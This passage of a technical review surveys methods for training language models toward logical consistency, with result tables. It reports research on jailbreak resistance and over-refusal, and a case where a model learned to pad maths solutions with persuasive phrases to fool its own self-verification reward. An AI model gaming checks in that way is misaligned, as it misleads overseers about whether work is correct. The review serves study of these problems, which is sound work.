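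Andrews reports no training experiments and presents the penalty as a supplement to other training signals. He also recommends having the model answer each group of questions in one role, such as a weather forecaster, because answers given in different roles need not agree.

The linear program can become impractically large because, as with semantic loss, the number of possible outcomes can double with each added event. Dragonevskiy therefore restricts the bettor to small groups of related statements, which makes the check manageable but misses some incoherence. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates for one seat a probability of 0.5. Any two of these forecasts are coherent, because the third candidate could have no chance, but all three together are incoherent because they add up to 1.5. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each candidate collects 0.5 and pays out at most 0.33.

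### Why next-token training leaves wordings unreconciled

Dragonevskiy's single-author preprint, published in September 2026 without outside peer review, also gives a reason such a penalty might be necessary. Suppose half the text in a training collection comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first writes formally 70% of the time and informally the rest, and the second does the reverse. A formal passage then has a 70% chance of coming from the first author, so a perfect next-token predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. A bettor can sell a ticket at 0.7 and buy one at 0.3, which guarantees a gain of 0.4 on two tickets, or 0.2 per unit staked.

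Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that the predictor has made no mistake, since style is evidence about who wrote the text, but replies that a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. More data or a larger model won't remove the gap between a model's answers to two wordings of the same claim, because next-token training never compares them. Adding a term to the loss that compares the two answers can remove it.

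Next-token training therefore doesn't guarantee agreement between wordings. The size of the gap in real models has to be measured, partly because chat models are trained further afterwards. Dragonevskiy measured four such models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for all of them. The highest median was 0.024. He accepted that result for the original measure but continued because he had later found larger violations between question formats in the data. When the same claim appeared as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, the average profit was 0.151 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.021 for the 3B version and 0.064 for the 7B version. Because he found this pattern only after the planned test had failed, it justified new experiments more than it confirmed the theory.

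### Training against a simulated bettor

The training experiments used a simulated bettor, which Dragonevskiy calls the trader. Let p₁ and p₂ be the model's probabilities for the same statement in the two formats. The trader can make two kinds of bet, with guaranteed profits of

|p(φ) + p(¬φ) − 1| / 2 and |p₁(φ) − p₂(φ)| / 2

where φ is a statement and ¬φ its negation. The first is positive when the probabilities of a statement and its negation don't add up to 1, and the second when the two formats get different answers. The loss is the ordinary loss on labelled facts plus λ times the trader's profit.

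The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with λ = 1 and compared it with a control model trained on the facts alone. The second added an anchor term, a part of the loss that ties the model to the facts:

μ (p − t)²

Here t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and the target for the negation is 1 − t. The main version used λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5. In the table, profit on negation is a median and profit between formats is an average, both measured on statements not in the training data. To answer chain questions, the model must combine several stated comparisons.

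| Training | Runs | Profit on negation | Profit between formats | Facts correct | Chain questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.099 | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| First experiment: facts | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| First experiment: facts and penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Second experiment: facts | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Second experiment: facts, penalty and anchor | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

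In the first experiment, the penalty almost eliminated the profit on negation, but the averages hide large differences between runs. One run reached 85.5% on facts and 97.5% on chain questions, about as good as the control. Two others collapsed into degenerate solutions, which satisfy the rules but carry little or no information about the facts, and their accuracy on chain questions fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model either gave every statement a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but were unrelated to the truth.

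With the anchor term, average accuracy on facts was slightly above the control's. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated and one scored 84.0% on chain questions, just below the required 85%. The smaller λ doesn't explain the improvement, since four runs with the anchor and λ = 1 averaged 95.1% on chain questions. But the second experiment also introduced a rule for keeping the best version of the model saved during training, so the anchor may not account for all of the improvement.

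The repair requires labels because the anchor uses the truth or falsity of each real-world statement, although one label sets the target for a statement, its negation and its rewordings. Statements about invented people and places have no target, so only the trader's penalty applies to them.

Some of the coherence carried over to transitivity, a rule that the trader never used. The average profit for this rule fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015, and it was below the untrained model's value in both versions with the anchor. Training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. In this model, ordinary fine-tuning therefore made related answers less coherent, even though it improved accuracy on facts.

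### How much does the trader contribute?

The anchor itself pushes the probabilities of a statement and its negation towards a total of 1, so part of the improvement might come from the anchor alone. Dragonevskiy tested this by removing the trader and keeping the anchor:

| Training | Profit on negation | Profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
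| Facts, anchor and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The anchor alone cut the profit on negation by a factor of 2.4, and adding the trader cut it by a further factor of about 80. The anchor did not reduce the profit between formats, so the whole reduction there came from the trader.

In these tests, a programmer had told the trader which statements were related. Ordinary text has no such list, so another experiment replaced the trader with a small network that had to find profitable bets itself. It divided its stake between four real opportunities and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. Over training, the share it put on the real ones rose from about 50% to 75%. The language model it trained became about as coherent as in the earlier tests and got 83.6% of facts right, but it answered only 73.5% of chain questions correctly.

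The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family. The profit between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on facts was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% for the control. The median profit on negation fell to nearly zero, but the average fell only from 0.221 to 0.076, so some statements must still have had large violations. On a form of negation that was not in the training data ("it is false that"), the median fell from 0.126 to 0.0052, well below the control. This was still far above the near-zero median on the familiar wording, so some of what the model had learned was specific to that wording.

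All of these statements come from templates, and Dragonevskiy has not tested the method on free text. He recorded his criteria for success in dated files that he kept himself, not in a public registry.

### Coherence and overconfidence at 7B

The settings that worked for the 1.5B model were less reliable for Qwen2.5-7B. The profit on negation fell from 0.118 to zero and the profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, but one of the four runs collapsed, with 51.3% of facts correct, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Dragonevskiy then halved λ to 0.15 and, separately, raised μ to 0.8. All four new runs stayed stable, with 76% to 80% of facts correct, but two runs per setting are too few to show that the problem is solved.

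The 7B model had another problem before any of this training. Dragonevskiy measured its confidence as

1 − H(p) / H(0.5), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This score is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 0.53 for 0.9 and 1 for complete certainty. The 7B model scored close to 1 on nearly every kind of question, although many questions concerned invented people and places, for which 0.5 is the appropriate estimate. The 1.5B model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

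Such confidence can make a model look coherent, because a model that is certain every statement is true satisfies the rules for paraphrase, transitivity and "and", and fails only on negation. The 7B model's low median profit in the original measurements may therefore partly reflect overconfidence. SmolLM3-3B, from another family, was more confident about real things than invented ones, so the problem may come from how some models are trained. The trader alone can't correct this error, because it makes no profit from answers that are certain and wrong but consistent with one another.

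### Training a second model to reconcile forecasts

Forecasts of real events eventually get labels when the outcomes become known. Andrews cites experiments by Chandak and colleagues (2025) in which training on such outcomes reduced arbitrage violations without a consistency term. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) combine outcomes with consistency penalties. They train a smaller model to revise forecasts from GPT-5.1, which has access to news searches, and leave GPT-5.1 itself unchanged.

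For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes three kinds of related question: its negation, alternatives of which exactly one must come true, and a chain in which each event implies the next, such as winning an election by at least 5% and winning it by at least 1%. GPT-5.1 forecasts every question, and the smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them. The smaller model's training loss gives roughly equal weight to the Brier score, violations of the probability rules and the distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The Brier score covers only the original questions, whose outcomes are known, while the other two terms also cover the generated ones.

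Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 1,587 questions published after the smaller model's release. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. The partition column covers negations and sets of alternatives, whose probabilities must add up to 1.

| Method | Brier score | Partition violations | Chain violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
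| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection onto coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two methods both removed every violation, but one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The trained model left some violations and was the most accurate. Much of its advantage came from the reasoning rather than the probabilities alone. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as with projection. Averaging ten forecasts achieved about two thirds of the full improvement with no training. The approach still depends on another model to write the related questions, and cost and running time have so far limited it to small groups.

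## How are large language models fine-tuned for consistency?

The symmetry loss of Li and colleagues compares the probabilities that a classifier gives to the label "contradiction" when it reads two sentences in each order. A language model that answers in sentences does not output a single probability for this label. Asked whether two sentences conflict, a chat model might write "Yes, they conflict", "They can't both be true" or a paragraph of reasoning with the same conclusion. The probability of the verdict is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, and there are far too many such texts to compute this sum.

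Using the probability of one fixed text instead is misleading. If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.8, the text has a probability of only about 0.01, even if the model would almost always reach the same verdict with different wording. Sampling a text avoids the sum, but gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of a token. Calanzone and colleagues avoided these problems by asking only yes-or-no questions.

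For longer answers, researchers use one of two substitutes. They can use the rule to choose a target text, then train the model on it with token-by-token cross-entropy. Or they can use reinforcement learning, scoring texts that the model has written and making the high-scoring ones more probable.

### New examples from old ones

The simplest way to get a target is to derive it from a labelled example. Asai and Hajishirzi did this with negated questions in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (2020). Their model trains on the original and negated questions, and a consistency term penalizes it for being much more confident about one than the other.

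The method derives new labels from existing ones, so it still needs labels to start from, and any mistake in a recorded answer carries over to the derived one. More recent methods take the training target from the model's own outputs.

### A majority vote across wordings

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) asks a model the same question in several wordings and uses the most common answer as a pseudo-label. Each task has a fixed set of permitted answers. For each wording, the method computes the model's probability for the text of each answer, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as that wording's vote. An answer needs more than half the votes to become the pseudo-label, c\*.

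Suppose seven of ten wordings lead to "entailment". The model then trains on "entailment" for all ten, with the loss

L_CCE = λ × (1/V) Σᵥ −log p(c\* | wording v)

where V is the number of wordings and λ is a weight. Two more terms bring the probabilities for the different wordings closer together. For each wording that voted for c\*, the method measures how far c\* leads its strongest rival. The wordings with the largest leads, up to a fixed number, form a confident group T. The rest form a group S, which includes the three dissenters and any weaker supporters. The two terms are

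L_jsd = β × JSD(q_t for all t in T)

L_flip = w × (1/|S|) Σ_{s in S} KL(q_s ‖ q̄_T)

Here q_v is the model's distribution over tokens at the positions of the majority answer under wording v, and q̄_T is the average over the confident group. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is the average KL divergence of several distributions from their mean. The weight w grows with the gap between the two groups' average log-probabilities for c\*. The full objective depends on the vote:

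| Vote | Loss |
|---|---|
| No answer has more than half | 0 |
| Unanimous and confident (T contains every wording) | L_CCE + L_jsd |
| Any other majority | L_CCE + L_jsd + L_flip |

Hejabi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of 11 datasets. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get the same answer. F1 is averaged over wordings and given on a scale from 0 to 100.

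| Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 (language inference) | 52.3% | 78.9% | 39.2 | 58.4 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 50.9% | 77.0% | 35.4 | 70.3 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 85.2% | 97.3% | 85.4 | 96.3 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3% | 75.2% | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| WiC (word senses) | 85.0% | 87.0% | 11.5 | 10.0 |
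| Average of all 11 | 66.9% | 78.5% | 47.5 | 56.5 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the vote. Training with L_CCE alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, compared with 11.6 and 8.9 for the full objective. An older method, swarm distillation, pulls every wording towards the others regardless of the answer each one gives. This method lowered agreement by 0.4 points and raised F1 by 1.4. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved about as much as Qwen under the full objective.

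On WiC, the untrained model already gave consistent answers but had a very low F1, so it had little to learn from the vote. All these experiments also used labels in a small way, because Hejabi and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its F1 on held-out labelled examples.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. When a model trained on one dataset was tested on the other ten, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement rose in 64. The three datasets with the weakest results, including WSC and WiC, were used only for testing. Unfamiliar framings may be harder for fine-tuned models than unfamiliar domains. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), five of six fine-tuned models had an error on unfamiliar domains within 0.03 of their error on familiar ones, and the sixth did better on the unfamiliar ones. But every model's error rose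 when problems were framed in unfamiliar ways.

### The same question without the misleading cue

A vote gives the answers to all wordings equal weight. If one version of a prompt contains a misleading cue, the answer to the version without it is a better target. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. A jailbreak is extra text, such as a role-playing story, that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

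The paper compares two kinds of training. Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on outputs:

1. The model answers a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. A program adds a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that the user likes a particular wrong option.
3. The model trains to give its clean answer to the prompt with the cue.

The loss is −log p(clean answer | prompt with cue), which is ordinary cross-entropy. Activation consistency training, which is new in the paper, works on the numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token. Its loss is the average over layers l and tokens t of

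‖h_{l,t}(prompt with cue) − h⁰_{l,t}(clean prompt)‖²

where h⁰ holds the activations of the model before training. It covers only the final stretch of text that the two prompts share, because training on every position was unstable. This method uses no answers at all.

A preliminary test suggested that the method would work. Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed the prompt with the cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%.

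The main sycophancy test used MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided that answer.

| Model | Before training | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
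| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The two methods did about equally well on the Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models, had less room to improve, and its accuracy on the unmodified questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with training on outputs and to 87.8% with training on activations.

Gemini's accuracy dropped to 66.4% when the target answers came from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Gemini itself. Training a model on answers it has just produced doesn't reduce its performance to an older model's level.

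For jailbreaks, the training data consisted of harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but fulfilled when asked with a jailbreak. ClearHarm and WildguardTest measure how often jailbreaks succeed. XSTest and WildJailbreak measure how often the model answers harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model and training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
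|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, outputs | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Training on outputs stopped far more jailbreaks than training on activations, but afterward Gemini refused over a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from about 2%. Training on activations usually caused few extra refusals. The refusal rates are rough, since the two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 requests. The training data contained only requests the model should refuse, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

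The two losses have different effects inside the network. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs made the answers to the two prompts more alike but moved their activations further apart. Using both losses on Gemini gave about the same result as training on outputs alone.

Both methods rely on the model responding well to the clean prompt. If it doesn't, the same training can make it consistently unsafe, so the researchers removed harmful requests that the model fulfilled even when the prompt was clean.

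### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency across a whole dataset. They search for a set of labels that fit together, then fine-tune the model on them. The score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well a pretrained model can predict each label yᵢ given the other labeled examples. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other under a simple rule, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

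Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims to label true or false:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The rule that "A beats B" and "B beats A" can't both be true prevents the labels from accepting both claims about honesty or both claims about code. It still allows them to rank lying above honesty and correct code above incorrect code. Mutual predictability favours ranking honesty and correct code higher, because these two labels fit a single idea of harmlessness that the model already has.

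Trying every set of labels is impossible for thousands of examples, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If two labels contradict each other, it compares the permitted combinations for that pair and takes the best-scoring one.
4. If the score U has risen, it keeps the change. If U has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T).

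The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step but only about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Early on, the search can therefore move away from a poor set of labels. It can also return to examples it has already labelled and correct them.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels and compared them with the same models trained on other labels. The tasks were checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), telling true claims from common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and picking the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca).

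| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | Labels from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On the first two tasks, the search came within about one point of training on the benchmark's correct answers. On Alpaca, where the test labels are the majority of four human judgements, it did better than training on one human judgement per pair.

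The method also supplied labels for training a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The resulting assistant did as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic model scored them, so the comparison isn't independent.

Most of the success comes from mutual predictability. On TruthfulQA, removing the logical rules made the results only moderately worse. On Alpaca, the search without them almost always ended by giving every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the others. The rules mainly prevent such degenerate solutions. A 2022 method that relies only on simple logical consistency did poorly, reaching 63% on TruthfulQA. The comparison isn't exact, because that method trains a small classifier on the model's activations instead of fine-tuning the model.

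The search can only find concepts that the model already connects with the task. Wen and colleagues tested this limit with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and the method did no better than chance.

### Agreement as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt and each one receives a reward. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes for each answer

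Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. The reward can come from any program or model, because the gradient doesn't have to pass through it. This makes the method suitable for long texts.

The simplest consistency reward compares several answers to one question. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, describe an earlier method, test-time reinforcement learning, that gives a reward of 1 to samples that match the majority answer and 0 to the others. If five of eight samples end in "42", each of the five gets an advantage of A = 0.77 and each of the other three gets A = −1.29. In the next round, the model will probably answer "42" more often, whether or not 42 is right.

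Xing and colleagues try to limit this risk by weighting each vote by how steady the model's confidence is as it writes. They also reduce the reward for the majority answer when the most confident response disagrees with it. For example, if that response has a confidence of 0.8 and the most confident response in the majority has 0.6, the reward falls from 1 to 0.75. A wrong majority still gets the full reward if it includes the most confident response.

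Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) point out in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* that majority voting also requires answers that a program can match. It doesn't work for essays, for example, because no two are the same. They instead reward answers that are probable according to a separate model, which replaces agreement among one model's answers with agreement between two models. Language models acting as judges preferred the trained versions to the untrained ones in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. Part of the gain may have little to do with the second model's knowledge, since for the smallest model tested, a second model with random weights still gave a win rate of 55.8%, compared with about 59% to 70% for models with trained weights.

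### Rewarding logical relations between different outputs

Agreement among samples tests the simplest invariant, that the same question should get the same answer. Several methods from 2026 reward relations between different kinds of output. *Weather-R1* (2026) rewards a model when its final answer is the option its reasoning best supports, as judged by a second model that reads only the reasoning. This reward has a weight of 0.3, alongside 0.1 for the right format and 0.6 for a correct answer, which still requires labels.

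Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, train a model using its verdicts on its own solutions. After solving a maths problem, the model is asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to what training with the correct answers achieved.

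With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made a "Yes" verdict more likely. Averaging the verdicts of four models didn't prevent the collapse, but including the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts largely did. A small anchor term was therefore mostly enough in this experiment.

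Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, reward agreement between what a model does and how it describes its own behaviour. The model answers a request and, in a separate prompt, states how it handles requests of that kind. A function φ scores how well the description predicts the behaviour. Training can then change either side:

- Explanation training keeps the behaviour fixed and rewards descriptions that predict it.
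- Behaviour training keeps the description fixed and rewards behaviour that matches it.

One experiment scored consistency exactly, using models trained to imitate 100 named biased coins. For half of the coins, the training data included only sequences of flips, never the probability of heads. The reward for stating a probability was the log-likelihood of the model's own flips under that probability. If the model produces seven heads and three tails, stating 0.7 scores 7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 = −6.1, while stating 0.2 scores −11.9.

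The researchers used R² to measure how well the model's statements matched its own coin flips. An R² of 1 means the statements are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always stating the average. For the 40 coins used in consistency training, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. For ten coins left out of that training, it reached 0.64, about the same as the 0.62 reached by a model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins. The model could therefore learn to describe its behaviour without being given the right description.

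In a second experiment, the behaviour was the model's response to a sensitive request, the description was a rule in ordinary language, and a panel of language-model judges supplied the score. After explanation training, another model could use the rule to predict 92% of refusals, up from 36%. Behaviour training lowered the failure rate on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. An accurate description of when a model fulfils harmful requests doesn't make the model safer, and behaviour training is only as good as the rule that the model states.

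Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, reward a relation closer to those of formal logic. Their models judge whether a conversation breaks any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. If breaking one rule breaks the set, the verdict on the whole set must equal the most severe verdict on any single rule:

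verdict(set) = max over i of verdict(rule i)

where "violated" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. All six models tested often broke this constraint, in roughly 40% to 80% of conversations with the full set. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that a reply about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke the rule on regulated advice when it saw only that rule. When it judged the full set, it found no violation.

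Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B to give a verdict on a whole set of rules that matches the verdicts it gave on each rule separately before training. Those separate verdicts vary between samples, so the reward is the estimated probability of a match. For example, if the model judges each of two rules violated half the time and never judges the others violated, the probability that at least one is violated is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the verdict "violated" earns a reward of 0.75. On conversations not used in training, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, as intended.

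They train the overall verdict to match the single verdicts, but note that the reverse would be equally valid, because the constraint doesn't show which side is wrong. Their choice risks teaching the model to repeat false alarms in its overall verdicts. If a judge wrongly found a violation in 2% of its checks of single rules, and the errors were independent, checking 57 rules would produce at least one false alarm in about 68% of harmless conversations.

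### What each method takes as given

All of these methods need some outputs that are better than the ones they correct. They differ in the assumed source of these better outputs and in what people still have to provide.

| Source of the target or reward | Assumption | Human input |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applied to a labelled example | The label and the rule are correct | Labels and rules |
| Majority across wordings | The most common answer is usually right | Equivalent wordings, and labels for choosing a version |
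| Answer to a clean prompt | The model responds well without the cue | Cues, and a filter for bad clean answers |
| Labels that predict one another | The model already has the concept | A task description and a simple logical rule |
| Majority among samples | The most common answer is usually right | Questions whose answers a program can match |
| The model's verdict on its solution | Checking is reliable and hard to fool | An evaluation question, and a few known answers for long training |
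| The model's description or behaviour | The side kept fixed is the one to match | A choice of side, and a scoring method |
| Separate verdicts on single rules | The separate verdicts are more reliable | A rule for combining verdicts |

Before training, researchers can use a small labelled sample to test some of these assumptions. Hejabi and colleagues compared the Qwen model's majority answers before training with the correct labels and found them least reliable on WSC, WiC and CB, a small language-inference dataset. On these three datasets, training made the answers more consistent but either lowered F1 or hardly changed it.

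## Can a network satisfy the constraints without being right?

A network that ignores its input can satisfy every NLI rule that Li and colleagues trained on, which is called a degenerate solution. One such network gives entailment, contradiction and neutral a probability of one third each, whatever the sentences are. The probability of contradiction is the same in both orders, so the symmetry loss is zero. The antecedent of the Berlin rule has a truth value of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which is below the consequent's 1/3, so that loss is zero as well. The losses for the other three transitivity rules are zero for the same reason. A network that always answers "contradiction" also satisfies all the rules.

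### Fewer contradictions, fewer violations

An implication is true whenever its antecedent is false, so a network can satisfy "if A, then B" by predicting that A is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Li and colleagues published counts that show how much of their improvement was vacuous. They ran two BERT models, one trained on labels only and the other on labels and rules, on 100,000 pairs of captions, with each pair in both orders.

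| Predictions for the two orders | Labels only | Labels and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral in both | 39,231 | 73,425 |
| Entailment in one, neutral in the other | 29,317 | 19,212 |
| Entailment in both | 4,649 | 2,036 |
| Contradiction in both | 10,712 | 4,025 |
| Contradiction in one only | 16,091 | 1,302 |

Only the last row breaks the symmetry rule, and the global violation rate fell from 16.1% with labels only to 1.3% with the rules. The antecedent holds when the model predicts contradiction in at least one order, which happened for 26,803 pairs with labels only and 5,327 with the rules. Among those pairs, the violation rate, called the conditional rate, fell from 60.0% to 24.4%. The global rate fell by a factor of about twelve because the model predicted contradiction five times less often and, where it still did, broke the rule two and a half times less often.

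The number of two-sided contradictions fell by more than 60%. It would have grown if training had mostly repaired one-sided contradictions by adding the missing half.

The transitivity results look similar. For the Berlin rule, the conditional rate hardly changed, while the share of triples in which the antecedent held (the global rate divided by the conditional rate) fell from about 3.6% to about 0.4%. For the rule that chains two entailments, the conditional rate fell from 16.0% to 15.1%, and that share fell from about 4.4% to 1.3%.

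Conditional rates fell much further for the two rules that begin with a neutral label, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The consequents of these rules only forbid contradiction or entailment between P and Z, so a model that predicts "neutral" more often in general will lower these rates even if its inference doesn't improve.

The drift toward neutral may still have been largely correct. Li and colleagues expected more neutral predictions because captions drawn at random from one topic are mostly unrelated. Accuracy on the labelled tests did not fall, but those tests have roughly equal numbers of the three labels and contain only about 7,000 neutral pairs, which Li and colleagues consider too few to represent the almost unlimited supply of unrelated sentences. Someone would have to annotate a sample of the unlabelled caption pairs to determine whether the network was correcting its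 errors or only satisfying the constraints by predicting neutral.

Li and colleagues consider some labels necessary because every prediction could otherwise drift to "neutral". Predicting "neutral" with high confidence for a labelled contradiction incurs a large loss, since cross-entropy grows without limit as the correct label's probability approaches zero. Giving the rules more weight on the unlabelled captions hurt accuracy most on SNLI, whose sentences come from the same domain. Li and colleagues suspect that the push towards "neutral" spread from the captions to SNLI.

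### Which side of an implication should change?

Denying the antecedent is often the right correction. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) illustrates this with the rule that all ravens are black. Suppose a network reports a raven that isn't black. It may have got the colour, the species or both wrong, or it may have found a real exception, such as a white raven. Because there are far more non-black objects than ravens, the most likely explanation is that the object isn't a raven.

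A differentiable rule can apply this correction too often or in the wrong place. Let a be the probability of "raven" and b the probability of "black". The product version of "not raven, or black" has the truth value 1 − a + ab, which rises at rate a as b increases and at rate 1 − b as a decreases. If training starts at a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 and follows this gradient, a² − (1 − b)² stays at 0.11, so when b reaches 1, a has fallen to √0.11, or about 0.33. Training has made "black" certain because "raven" was fairly probable at the start, but "raven" is no longer fairly probable at the end.

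A second fault affects objects that already obey the rule. For a green leaf, a and b are both near 0, so the rule is almost fully true, but the pressure to lower a is still at its maximum of 1. Such objects are far more common than ravens, so most of the gradient goes into lowering antecedents that are already low.

Other implications have different faults. Gödel's implication never changes the antecedent, so it can't make the most common correction. The product implication, b/a, pushes the consequent b upwards at a rate of 1/a, which is greatest when the antecedent a is least probable. If "raven" has a probability of 0.1 and "black" is near 0, the rate is 10.

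Van Krieken and colleagues offer two remedies for the pressure on satisfied rules. The first changes how the loss combines examples. It uses the root mean square of the violations a(1 − b), so an example that obeys the rule contributes no gradient. The second passes the truth value I of the implication through an S-shaped curve:

S(I) = [(1 + e^(s/2)) × σ(s(I − ½)) − 1] / (e^(s/2) − 1), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

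The curve still runs from 0 to 1 but is nearly flat at both ends. With s = 9, the pressure on the antecedent for the green leaf falls from 1 to about 0.1.

They also measured the gradient's effect in practice. A network learned to read handwritten digits with 1% of the images labelled, helped by rules such as "if two images show the same digit and one is a 3, so is the other". In the table, the third column is the share of the total gradient that raised consequents, and the last is the fraction of that share for which the consequents were actually true. Random guessing would score about 10% in the last column.

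| Logic | Accuracy | Gradient on consequents | Of which correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 95.2% | – | – |
| Product, "not A, or B" | 96.5% | 8% | 72% |
| Product, b/a | 94.8% | 62% | 4% |
| Gödel, "not A, or B" | 95.3% | 32% | 31% |
| Gödel, b unless b ≥ a | 95.0% | 100% | 11% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 50% | 86% |

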